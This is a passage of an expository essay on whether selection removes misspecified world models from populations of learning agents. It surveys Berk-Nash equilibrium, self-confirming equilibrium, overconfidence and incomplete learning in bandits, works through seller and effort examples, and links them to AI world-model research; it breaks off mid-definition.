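# Can selection remove wrong world models from a population of agents that learn from their own experience?

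## The argument that selection removes error, and what it assumes

Agents from shopkeepers to robots learn how their surroundings work by acting and watching the results. The explanations they can consider and the data their actions produce limit what they can learn this way. Economists call learning misspecified when the true explanation is not among those the learner can consider, and they have worked out in some detail what such learners end up believing and doing. AI researchers face the same problem when they train an agent that uses a learned model of its environment.

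Suppose a hundred sellers offer the same good in a hundred separate towns. Each season, every seller charges either 2 or 10 per unit, looks at sales records, and revises an idea of how demand responds to price. Between seasons, sellers who earned little tend to adopt the way of thinking of sellers who earned a lot. After enough seasons, will the wrong ideas about demand have disappeared, or can a seller with the right idea earn less than the others and drop out instead?

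The two prices come from an example in *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020), which studies this question. Actual sales at price *a* are 42 − 4*a* plus a random shock with mean zero and variance one. On average, a price of 2 therefore sells 34 units and brings in 68, while a price of 10 sells 2 units and brings in 20. The better price is 2, but the sellers do not know the demand curve.

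### World models, beliefs and fit

An agent's world model is the set of hypotheses it can entertain about how actions produce outcomes. Its belief assigns weights to those hypotheses, and data determine the weights. For a seller who assumes that demand is a straight line, each hypothesis is a pair of numbers (an intercept and a slope), and the world model is the set of pairs the seller considers possible. The world model is correctly specified if it contains the true pair, 42 and 4; otherwise it is misspecified. A world model with only one hypothesis is dogmatic, because no data can change the agent's belief.

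AI researchers use the term "world model" more loosely than economists do. In the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model is at its core something that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds a belief over possible states and a mechanism for updating it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term ambiguous, since even a plain action policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world. In the economists' vocabulary, a trained predictor is closer to a belief, which is what the network has learned so far, and the world model is everything the network could have learned to represent. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the economists' definition to AI agents, with the set of hypotheses representing an agent's inductive biases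 and representational limits.

The standard measure of how badly a hypothesis fits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and Q_θ(y | a) the probability under hypothesis θ. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y \mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as the hypothesis assigns low probability to things that in fact happen. Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all wrong ends up believing those with the smallest divergence from the data. That is the best-fitting belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to learners who also act, for whom the divergence is an average over actions, weighted by how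 often the learner takes each one.

The weighting strongly affects what the seller comes to believe. For two normal distributions with variance one, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. In one of the misspecified world models in Fudenberg and Lanzani's example, the seller admits only intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 3/2 to 5/2. If all the data come from a price of 2, true average sales are 34 and the closest prediction this world model allows is 29 (intercept 32, slope 3/2), a divergence of 5²/2 = 12.5. If all the data come from a price of 10, true average sales are 2 and the closest prediction it allows is 3 (intercept 28, slope 5/2), a divergence of 0.5. The demand curve and the world model are the same in both cases, but the seller arrives at different beliefs because the price was different. Data are called self-generated when, as here, their distribution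 depends on the learner's own actions.

An agent then chooses its perceived best reply, the action that would be optimal if its belief were true. The seller with data from price 2 expects to sell 32 − 15 = 17 units at price 10 and earn 170, compared with 58 at its present price. It therefore raises its price to 10, and its real earnings fall from 68 to 20. When beliefs and actions shape each other until neither changes, economists call the result a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They call it a self-confirming equilibrium if the belief matches everything observed and so can be wrong only about actions not taken.

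### Learning within a model and selection between models

Learning cannot repair a misspecified world model by itself, because Bayes' rule shifts probability only among hypotheses to which the agent already gives some. Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that, on a purely Bayesian account, every misspecification lasts forever. Removing the error requires changing the world model, and selection is one process that could change it.

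In Fudenberg and Lanzani's set-up, each generation of agents fits its hypotheses to the previous generation's data and plays a perceived best reply. The share of the population holding each world model then changes. The rule for this change can take many forms, but the main requirement is that if the holders of one world model earn more on average than the holders of another, the ratio of the first group to the second must rise. Offspring (or imitators, if the process is social) inherit the world model but not the beliefs, the strategy or the data, and they draw their own conclusions from what they see. Fudenberg and Lanzani compare this to cross-validation in statistics, which fits a model to one batch of data and scores it on the next, except that here the score is earnings.

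He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, separate learning from selection more sharply. They assume that the population shares of world models change much more slowly than agents learn, so they hold the shares fixed until beliefs and behaviour have settled, and then compare payoffs. A world model's fitness is the true average payoff of the agents who hold it, not the payoff they expect. Almost everyone holds the resident world model, and a small new group holds the entrant. The resident is evolutionarily stable against the entrant if, for every sufficiently small entrant group, it earns at least as much as the entrant in every equilibrium, and fragile if it earns strictly less in every equilibrium. If it earns at least as much in some equilibria and less in others, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the population is in.

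Much of what follows depends on whether agents face a decision problem or a game. In a decision problem, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and chance, while in a game it also depends on what others do. The sellers in their separate towns face a decision problem, but two sellers in the same town would be in a game.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the machine-learning counterpart, population-based training (PBT), which trains many networks in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones that have altered training settings. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model PBT as fast learning inside each network and slower selection and mutation across the population, and connect the slower process to equations from evolutionary biology. PBT has also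 been applied to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained populations of eight learners that beat eight independent runs with the same computing budget on four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use.

### The case for optimism

The simple argument that selection removes error has four steps: a correct world model yields true beliefs, true beliefs yield the best action, the best action earns the most, and whatever earns the most spreads through the population.

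Selection sometimes does remove a wrong world model. Suppose 99 per cent of the sellers hold a dogmatic world model whose single hypothesis has intercept 32 and slope 3/2. They expect 170 from the high price, always charge it, and earn 20. The remaining 1 per cent have a correct world model, have learned the true demand curve, charge 2 and earn 68. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard rule that multiplies each group's share by its payoff relative to the average, the ratio of correct to dogmatic sellers grows by a factor of 68/20 = 3.4 every season. Sellers with the correct world model make up 57 per cent of the population after four seasons and more than 99 per cent after eight. Selection has removed the error almost entirely, even though the dogmatic sellers could not correct it themselves and learned nothing from the sales figures.

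Economists have used this kind of reasoning since the early 1950s, mostly to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it through Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. In Friedman's version, firms that happen to act as informed profit-maximisers would prosper and expand, however they made their decisions. Other firms would lose resources and could eventually survive only with outside money. An economist could then treat the surviving firms as if they all knew how to maximise profit.

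Applied to world models, the argument needs four assumptions:

1. An agent with the correct world model learns the truth from the data it gets.
2. A better fit to the data leads to a better action.
3. An agent's payoff depends only on its own action.
4. The correct world model is among the variants that arise.

Every one of them can fail.

### How the assumptions can fail

A correct world model contains the true hypothesis along with others, and the data may not distinguish them. Suppose a seller admits every straight line as a possible demand curve but has only ever seen sales at a price of 10, where they average 2. The true line predicts those sales, but so does a line with intercept 7 and slope 1/2, so both have a divergence of zero. A seller who has settled on the false line expects a price of 2 to sell 6 units and bring in 12, which is less than the 20 now coming in. The seller therefore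 keeps the price at 10 and never sees the sales that would expose the mistake. This seller earns exactly as little as the dogmatic ones. Esponda and Pouzo credit older work on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) with the general point that an agent can rationally stop experimenting before it learns the truth when experiments are costly. Forced experiments would correct the seller's mistake, but Fudenberg and Lanzani expect them to be rare, and so to work much more slowly than the changes of world model they study.

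A world model that fits better does not guarantee a better action. An agent that knows the whole truth will choose the best action almost by definition, but selection often acts on world models that are all wrong somewhere. Suppose the residents are sellers with the single hypothesis "intercept 28, slope 5/2". They expect to earn 46 at the low price of 2 and 30 at the high price of 10, so they charge 2 and earn 68. This is the better price, even though their hypothesis fits badly, with a divergence of 60.5 at that price. Suppose a few entrants then arrive who consider every intercept from 28 to 32 and every slope from 3/2 to 5/2. They learn from the residents' sales records and form a belief with a divergence of only 12.5, but it leads them to charge 10 and earn 20. Selection therefore removes the better-fitting world model as long as nearly all the records come from sellers who charge 2.

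AI researchers call a version of this objective mismatch. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), summarising the debate, reports that one-step predictive accuracy, the usual training target, is often uncorrelated with how well an agent controls anything, and that a model that is accurate only where the task needs it can support strong control. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a video world model, and trained that model on the resulting controller's success instead of the accuracy of its predicted frames. The model's pixel error on the next frame was 17 per cent higher than that of a conventionally trained model, but controllers trained with it succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often than under a standard pixel-fitting method, averaged over five simulators. The tests involved no real robots, but the direction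 of the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictive accuracy and payoff rise together.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also gives a general theorem about how world models rank policies, which are rules for choosing actions. In a finite environment where policies may change over time, any world model that neither treats all policies as equally good nor reproduces their true ranking exactly must reverse the true order of at least one pair. This is a fairly weak result, since a reversal harms the agent only if the agent has to choose between those two policies. But an agent that searches for the policy with the highest predicted value will tend to find policies whose value its world model overstates, so reversals are probably more dangerous than their number suggests.

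In games, the argument fails for a different reason. Nobody can earn more in a decision problem than an agent who knows the truth and acts on it, but in a game the other players respond to how an agent behaves, and a mistaken agent may provoke better responses than a well-informed one. He and Libgober give the example of two firms selling in one market. An entrant that somewhat underestimates how strongly extra output depresses the price will produce more, a correctly informed rival will cut back, and the entrant comes out ahead. Selection itself can also change payoffs, even without a rival who watches and responds. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already warned that the profitability ranking of decision rules might change with market conditions. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that grow out of retained earnings, and finds that profit-maximisers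 do drive out the rest under reasonable conditions. Yet as the surviving firms grow and shrink, prices change, relative profits change with them, and the economy may cycle without ever settling at the efficient outcome.

Finally, selection can only spread what is already in the population. In 1950, Alchian compared the market to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Enke replied that where competition is active enough, the survivors will still be close to the optimum. He has to assume that some competitors start out close to it, and for world models that is a strong assumption. In one case that Fudenberg and Lanzani study, newcomers widen the residents' world model only slightly, by adding hypotheses near the old ones. A seller who admits intercepts up to 32 and slopes up to 5/2 would need many such steps to reach an intercept of 42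 and a slope of 4, and if one of those steps lowers earnings, selection can stop there.

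## How a learner's own actions fix what it comes to believe

The seller whose model allows intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 3/2 to 5/2 raised its price from 2 to 10 because sales at the low price had made the high price look better. Sales at 10 then lead it to believe in the line with intercept 28 and slope 5/2, which makes the low price look better, so it goes back to 2, where sales return it to its earlier belief. A learner's actions determine its data, the data determine its belief, and the belief determines its next action. What agents with a given world model earn, and therefore how they fare under selection, depends on where this loop settles, if it does.

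### Data from outside

The loop is easier to understand with one link cut. Suppose the seller only reads records that someone else produced at a fixed price, and gives some initial weight to two demand lines, θ₁ and θ₂. Each sales figure multiplies the odds between the lines by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. By the law of large numbers, the logarithms of these ratios average out, and after *t* observations the odds are roughly

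$$\frac{\mu_t(\theta_2)}{\mu_t(\theta_1)} \approx \frac{\mu_0(\theta_2)}{\mu_0(\theta_1)}\; e^{-t\,[K(\theta_2)-K(\theta_1)]}$$

where μ₀ and μₜ are the weights at the start and after *t* observations, and K(θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo use this sketch to explain why the divergence governs what a Bayesian believes. At a price of 2, the line with intercept 32 and slope 3/2 has a divergence of 12.5, and the line with intercept 28 and slope 5/2 has one of 60.5. One typical sales figure therefore shifts the odds towards the first line by a factor of about e⁴⁸. The seller becomes certain almost at once, and neither line is true.

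Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) established the general result for data of this kind, and Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended it to much richer sets of hypotheses. Berk also found an exception. When several hypotheses fit equally well, the belief need not converge. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the observer considers only two possibilities, that heads has probability 1/4 or 3/4. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and every tail divides them by three. A surplus of five heads makes the observer 243 to 1 sure of one falsehood, and a later surplus of five tails makes it equally sure of the other. The belief keeps swinging between the two forever. With a correct world model and outside data that can distinguish the hypotheses, the belief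 would converge to the truth.

### The Berk-Nash condition

Now restore the missing link. Write *x* for an action and σ(*x*) for the share of the time the agent takes it. Esponda and Pouzo measure the misfit of a hypothesis by

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\; E_{Q(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(Y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y\mid x)}\right]$$

which averages the divergence over the actions in proportion to their use. The behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over hypotheses that meets two conditions:

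1. Every action the agent uses maximises its expected payoff under μ.
2. μ gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ).

In a game, each player has such a belief, and the true distribution Q also depends on the other players' actions. Replacing the second condition with the requirement that beliefs be correct gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

For the seller with intercepts from 28 to 32, neither price alone meets both conditions, which is why it kept switching, but a mixture of the two does. Let σ be the share of its records that come from price 2. When σ is near one quarter, the best-fitting slope is at its upper limit of 5/2, and the best-fitting intercept is 27 + 12σ. At exactly one quarter, the intercept is 30 and both prices appear to bring in 50. Below a quarter, the low price looks better, so the seller charges it and the share rises. Above a quarter, the high price looks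 better and the share falls. A seller who keeps all its records therefore never settles on a price, but ends up charging 2 about a quarter of the time and 10 the rest. It earns 32 on average, when it could earn 68. The longer memory lowers its earnings, since a seller who kept only the latest season's records would alternate between the prices and earn 44 on average.

Esponda and Pouzo's version of the example has the same true demand but admits intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. This world model excludes the truth in the same direction but by less. In its only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and earns about 66.7. Selection would hardly favor a seller who knew the true demand curve over this one.

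Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium under mild conditions, the main one being that no hypothesis may rule out something that can happen unless neighbouring hypotheses allow for it. They also prove that if players keep updating by Bayes' rule, keep choosing perceived best replies, and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. (The proof adds small random shocks to payoffs, so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs.) The converse result is weaker. It needs suitable initial beliefs, a condition that rules out ties like the coin's, and players who make mistakes that vanish over time. The concept identifies the possible resting points but doesn't guarantee that a learner will reach one.

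### Wrong about what it sees, or only about what it does not

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, had earlier defined the self-confirming equilibrium, in which a player can be wrong only about what does not happen in play. In the formula above, this requires the misfit to be exactly zero at the actions in use, while a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the smallest misfit that the world model allows.

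A seller who always charges 10 and believes demand has an intercept of 7 and a slope of 1/2 is wrong only about the low price, which it never tries. A few trials at that price would expose its error. More trials at these prices would not correct a seller who already charges 2 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. This seller expects 25 sales at the low price and gets 34, and expects 5 at the high price and gets 2. It keeps its belief because every other demand line it can consider fits its sales worse overall.

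Esponda and Pouzo state that if an agent's world model contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, and if the data also identify the truth, it is a Nash equilibrium. Without that second condition, even an agent with a correct model can fail to learn the truth. A self-confirming equilibrium may not be a Berk-Nash equilibrium for a given world model, because it allows any beliefs about untried actions, while the world model may restrict them.

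### The same world model can favour different actions

The seller's perceived best reply changed with its records, although its world model stayed the same. The same thing happens in an example by Esponda and Pouzo, based on a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor, however, assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback, which ignores regression to the mean. If it criticises everything below average and praises the rest, students improve by 0.80 on average after criticism and get worse by 0.80 after praise. The instructor attributes both changes to its feedback, so criticism looks useful even for fairly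 good performances. If it then praises only performances more than two standard deviations above average, praised students get worse by 2.37 on average and criticised ones improve by 0.06. The apparent advantage of criticism grows from 1.60 to 2.43, although the only change is in who gets criticised. In the example, the process stops because the instructor loses reputation by criticising good work. As that loss goes to zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

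A wrong belief of this kind does not always lead to a wrong action. In another of their examples, a worker faces a tax schedule whose rate rises with income but believes the marginal rate is constant. If the worker's world model also makes tax proportional to income, the worker learns the average rate, mistakes it for the marginal one and works too much. If the world model allows a constant term as well, and income shocks are normally distributed, the best-fitting slope equals the true expected marginal rate at the worker's own level of effort, and the worker chooses the right effort. Both world models are wrong, but only the first lowers the worker's payoff, so selection does not favor a correct model over the second.

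### Overconfidence

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain of something false about itself and learns about something else. In one of their specifications, with a quadratic cost of effort, average output is

$$(a+e)\,b-\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

where *a* is ability, *e* is effort and *b* is the return to effort. Let the true values be *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. An agent that believes in a return of *b* chooses *e* = *b*, so a fully informed agent would choose an effort of 1 and produce 1.5. The overconfident agent is certain that *a* = 2 and uses its output to learn about *b*.

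Start it at the correct effort of 1. It observes an average output of 1.5, solves 3*b* − 0.5 = 1.5 and concludes that *b* is 0.667. If its effort could not change, the matter would end there, with a false belief and the right action. But the agent now lowers its effort to 0.667. It expects this to produce 1.556 and gets 1.444, because the true return to effort is 1, not 0.667, and the cut in effort therefore lowers output instead of raising it. To account for the new disappointment it revises *b* to 0.625, then to 0.619, and so on. The process stops where the agent's effort produces data that support that same effort:

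$$b=\frac{1+b}{2+b},\qquad\text{so}\quad b^2+b-1=0\quad\text{and}\quad b\approx 0.618$$

True output is then 1.427, about 5 per cent below the best possible. By learning from its own data, the agent reaches a worse belief and takes a worse action than it would have with data from a constant effort of 1. Heidhues and colleagues prove this for the class of cases in which the best action does not rise with ability.

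The final belief is wrong, but it predicts the agent's average output exactly, so the agent's past prediction errors have the same distribution as the noise it expected. The agent would discover the mistake only by trying a different effort, which it sees no reason to do. At an effort of 1, for example, it would predict an output of 1.354 and get 1.5. Heidhues and colleagues show that, as long as effort and the unknown return stay within fixed limits, beliefs converge to the same point even when the agent plans ahead and takes the value of information into account.

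The size of the damage depends on the setting. In another specification, where the agent has to match its action to an unknown state, the loss can be an arbitrarily large multiple of the overconfidence. The agent also ends up further from the optimum when wrong actions cause larger losses, because it needs a more pessimistic explanation for them. Underconfidence does less damage because it corrects itself. An agent with true ability 1 that is certain its ability is 0.5 would infer a return of 1.33 if it kept its effort at 1, but the estimate falls to 1.28 as it learns from its own data and adjusts its effort. Overconfidence causes no long-run loss if ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through a single combined figure. A team member who overrates itself and underrates its colleagues by the same amount still gets the team's total ability right, so it chooses the right effort.

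*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2020) tested the theory in the laboratory. Overconfident subjects repeatedly chose suboptimal actions and misread the results, and the opportunity to experiment sometimes left them worse off, as the model predicts. This finding fits poorly with the common view that biased people mainly need more feedback.

### When beliefs or actions keep moving

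A Berk-Nash equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best reply to every belief that best fits the data the action produces. The overconfident agent's effort of 0.618 qualifies, because only one value of *b* best fits the data and 0.618 is the only best effort given that value. The price of 10 does not qualify for a seller who considers every straight line possible, because the true line also fits the records from that price and makes 2 the better choice. Uniformly strict equilibria are the most stable, since a learner whose belief starts close enough to such an equilibrium will probably stay there permanently.

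A weaker condition is necessary for an action to last at all. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) recounts a 2021 result by Fudenberg and co-authors that Bayesian learning can settle only on "uniform" equilibria. In these, every prediction that ties for the best fit is compatible with some belief that supports the action. In the coin example, an observer who swings between near-certainty of 1/4 and near-certainty of 3/4 will stick to one bet only if it looks good under both beliefs.

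If no action passes this test, behaviour never settles. Dai and colleagues credit Yaw Nyarko with the first example, a 1991 paper in which a monopolist has a wrong model of demand and its prices cycle forever. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto developed general methods for such cases in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019). Earlier work had mostly ruled these cases out by assumption.

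One might hope that random exploration would break a cycle or correct a false belief. Dai and colleagues test this hope on Thompson sampling, a widely used rule under which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current belief, acts as if it were true, and updates. Their basic case has two actions and two hypotheses that disagree about which action is better. The outcome depends on which hypothesis the data from each action favour:

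| What the data favour | Long-run belief | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis, after the action it favours | Certainty of one of them, with early luck deciding which | None if the winner favours the better action, otherwise a constant loss per period |
| The same hypothesis after both actions | Certainty of that hypothesis | None if it favours the better action, otherwise a constant loss per period |
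| The rival of each hypothesis, after the action it favours | Permanent fluctuation | A constant average loss per period |

Dai and colleagues call the first case self-confirming, but they use the word more loosely than Levine and Fudenberg do. They require only that the winning hypothesis fit better than its rival, so it may still fit badly.

A seller whose world model contains only the two lines from the start of this section falls into the third case. If the line with intercept 32 is true, the best price is 10, but each sales figure at that price moves the log-odds against that line by an average of 112. If the line with intercept 28 is true, the best price is 2, where each figure moves the log-odds against that line by an average of 48. The log-odds have no trend in the long run, so these movements must cancel out, which happens when the seller charges 10 for 30 per cent of the time and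 2 for 70 per cent. These shares are also those of a mixed Berk-Nash equilibrium, so random exploration has not improved the mix of prices. Dai and colleagues place such behaviour outside the Berk-Nash framework because neither beliefs nor actions settle. They are right about beliefs, but the average shares of the two prices do settle. The seller earns 53.6 on average. A seller whose world model contains both lines and everything between them earns only 32, even though its model fits its data much better, with an average divergence of 13.5 against 42.5.

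Dai and colleagues also analyse a pricing problem where the firm has the slope of demand wrong and is choosing between two intercepts. If the firm overestimates how sensitive customers are to price, its belief always converges, but it may settle on the wrong price. If it underestimates their sensitivity, its belief may fluctuate forever. At the high price, it sells less than either hypothesis predicts, which favours the low intercept and hence the low price. At the low price, it sells more than either predicts, which favours the high intercept and hence the high price. With many hypotheses, they expect such fluctuation to involve only a few surviving hypotheses or to end in certainty about one. Exploration cannot add the hypothesis that the agent lacks in any of these cases.

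### Actions that change the next situation

So far an action has affected the data but not the agent's circumstances. In a Markov decision process, the formal setting of reinforcement learning, each action also affects which state the agent faces next. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended their concept to this setting. A hypothesis is now a complete set of transition probabilities Q_θ(*s*′ | *s*, *x*) from state *s* and action *x* to the next state *s*′, and its misfit is

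$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,x} m(s,x)\sum_{s'}Q(s'\mid s,x)\,\ln\frac{Q(s'\mid s,x)}{Q_\theta(s'\mid s,x)}$$

where *m*(*s*, *x*) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state *s* taking action *x*. In equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal under its belief, the belief minimises this misfit, and *m* is the distribution that the strategy really produces. Behaviour now shapes the data in two ways, through the actions the agent tries and through the states it gets to see.

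Their example of a job seeker shows the second effect. Firms fire more people when new offers are scarce, but the worker believes that offers are equally likely at all times. Much of its searching happens just after it has lost a job, when offers are scarce, so it becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. Accepting more jobs also means that more of its searches begin with a dismissal, which reinforces its pessimism.

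In a static problem, an agent never expects to lose by learning more. When states change, however, an action can be optimal for a patient agent that holds its belief constant but suboptimal if the agent expects to revise that belief. Esponda and Pouzo therefore justify their equilibrium for patient agents only in steady states where the agent thinks it has nothing left to learn.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, address a difficulty in computing these equilibria, which is that the action an agent thinks best can change abruptly when its beliefs change slightly. They reward the agent for acting somewhat randomly, so that its policy varies smoothly with the hypothesis, and use a bandit algorithm to choose among hypotheses by how well each fits the data that its own policy generates. In a test with three states, two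 actions and four hypotheses, the algorithm chose the best-fitting hypothesis in about 82 per cent of rounds by the end of 1,500. The test was easy because all four hypotheses were the true process mixed with different amounts of noise, so the least noisy one fitted best whatever the agent did.

Their method also has a deeper problem, which is that it measures each hypothesis's misfit under that hypothesis's own policy, while an equilibrium compares all hypotheses under the same policy. For the seller with two lines, the method would choose the line with intercept 28 and a price of 2. That line has a misfit of 60.5 at its own price, and the other line has a misfit of 112.5 at its own price of 10. But at a price of 2 the other line's misfit is only 12.5, so a seller who learned from sales at that price would abandon the chosen line at once. *Epistemic Traps* applies Berk-Nash rationalizability,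 a more permissive relative of this equilibrium concept, to language models.

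## A correct model can stop learning and earn less

The optimistic argument about selection assumes that an agent with a correct world model learns the truth. The seller who allowed for every possible demand line but had only seen sales at a price of 10 was one exception. A simpler problem with two options shows how often such an agent fails to learn the truth, and how it then does against an agent with a wrong model.

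### A learner that gives up too early

An agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe one pays 0.45 on average, and the agent knows this. The risky one pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent starts out thinking the success rate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, updates by Bayes' rule, and always picks the option with the higher expected payoff in the next round. The true rate is 0.7, so the agent's world model is correctly specified.

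The agent first expects the risky option to pay 0.5, so it tries that option. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3 and each failure divides them by 7/3, so the agent's belief depends only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. Once failures outnumber successes by one, the agent gives the rate of 0.7 a probability of 0.3 and expects the risky option to pay 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is less than the safe option's 0.45, so the agent switches. Payoffs from the safe option contain no information about the risky one, so the agent's belief stops changing and it never switches back.

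Let *r* be the probability that failures ever take the lead. Either the first trial fails, or it succeeds and failures must then gain two steps, each with probability *r*, so *r* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*². The relevant solution is *r* = 3/7. Of the agents who give up, 70 per cent do so after one trial. The expected long-run payoff is 4/7 × 0.70 + 3/7 × 0.45, or about 0.59.

Suppose an agent has a dogmatic world model and is wrongly certain that the success rate is 0.8. It always chooses the risky option and earns 0.70. An agent that knew the true rate would earn the same, so the dogmatic agent has an advantage only over a learner that may never discover the true rate.

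Suppose each agent learns only from its own trials, and newcomers inherit a world model but start learning afresh. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of dogmatic agents to correct learners grows by a factor of 0.70/0.593 = 1.18 per generation. A dogmatic group that starts at 1 per cent of the population becomes the majority after 28 generations. Selection also doesn't move the dogmatic belief from 0.8 towards 0.7, because any fixed belief above 0.45 leads to the same choices and payoff. If newcomers inherited beliefs as well, the dogmatic agents would lose their advantage, because correct learners who had persisted would pass on their near-certain belief of 0.7.

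If the true rate were 0.3, the result would be the opposite. The dogmatic agent would still choose the risky option and earn 0.30. The correct learner's failures would be certain to outnumber its successes at some point, and it would then settle on the safe option and earn 0.45. Averaged over the two rates the correct learner considers possible, it earns about 0.52 and the dogmatic agent 0.50. But a population in one fixed environment faces only one of those rates, and selection favours whichever world model suits that environment. If the rate is 0.7, selection would favour the correct model only if the population also faced environments where the rate is 0.3.

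### How common such traps are

Economists have studied this kind of failure since 1974, when Rothschild considered a seller with a finite set of prices in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Even if the seller follows the best possible policy, which accounts for the future value of information, it may never identify the best price. Rothschild called this "incomplete learning", according to Keskin and Zeevi (2017) in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under general conditions such an agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some problems.

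Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for when agents that never experiment deliberately can get stuck on an inferior action. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if the action it recommends is not the best one, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that action's average payoff. If there are finitely many hypotheses and none is a decoy, the total loss of an agent that always acts on its best-fitting hypothesis grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy, an agent that starts with one observation of each action has a positive probability of acting on the decoy forever.

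In the two-option problem, a rate of 0.3 is a decoy when the true rate is 0.7, because an agent that believes it chooses the safe option and predicts that option's payoff correctly. An agent that believed the rate was 0.7 when it was really 0.3 would choose the other option and discover the error, so 0.7 is not a decoy. The seller who always charges 10 also believes a decoy, the line with intercept 7 and slope 1/2. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of several standard problems, including those where payoffs are linear in the features of an action. However, the probability of getting stuck can be very small, and in some linear problems enough variety in the agent's circumstances prevents it.

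A pricing example in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows that the probability can also be large. A seller offers a price *p* between 0.5 and 1.5 to one customer at a time. The probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the seller knows that one of these formulas is true. At a price of 1, both give a probability of one half. A seller who assigns the second formula a probability of two thirds expects to earn the most at exactly this price, and sales at this price cannot change the probability the seller assigns to either formula.

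Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief of a seller who maximises immediate revenue can approach two thirds but never cross it. If the seller starts with even odds, it always ends up at the uninformative price when the second line is true, and does so half the time when the first is true. When the second line is true, it earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price of 1.33 would earn 0.533. A rival in another town whose fixed, false idea of demand led it to charge any price above 1 would earn more than this correct learner.

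### Why small adjustments do not add up to knowledge

An agent with two options can stop varying its action altogether. When actions lie on a continuous scale, a small change in belief usually changes the action a little, and observations at two different actions give information about both the intercept and the slope of a line. Even so, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that this information usually does not accumulate enough for the agent to learn the truth.

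In their model, the agent chooses a number *x*ₜ from an interval in each period and observes

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where the noise is standard normal. The agent knows neither α nor β. Its normal prior allows for every possible pair, and it updates by Bayes' rule, so neither its world model nor its reasoning is at fault. It chooses *x*ₜ by some rule from its current belief. The rule may maximise the immediate payoff or be a rule of thumb.

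Write *a* and *b* for the agent's estimates of the intercept and the slope, and *h*(*a*, *b*) for the action it would take if it were certain of them. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. Near certainty, the action changes smoothly with the belief, without jumps or kinks.
2. At the true values, *h*_b ≠ *h* · *h*_a, where the subscripts denote partial derivatives. Kaji and colleagues call this transversality.

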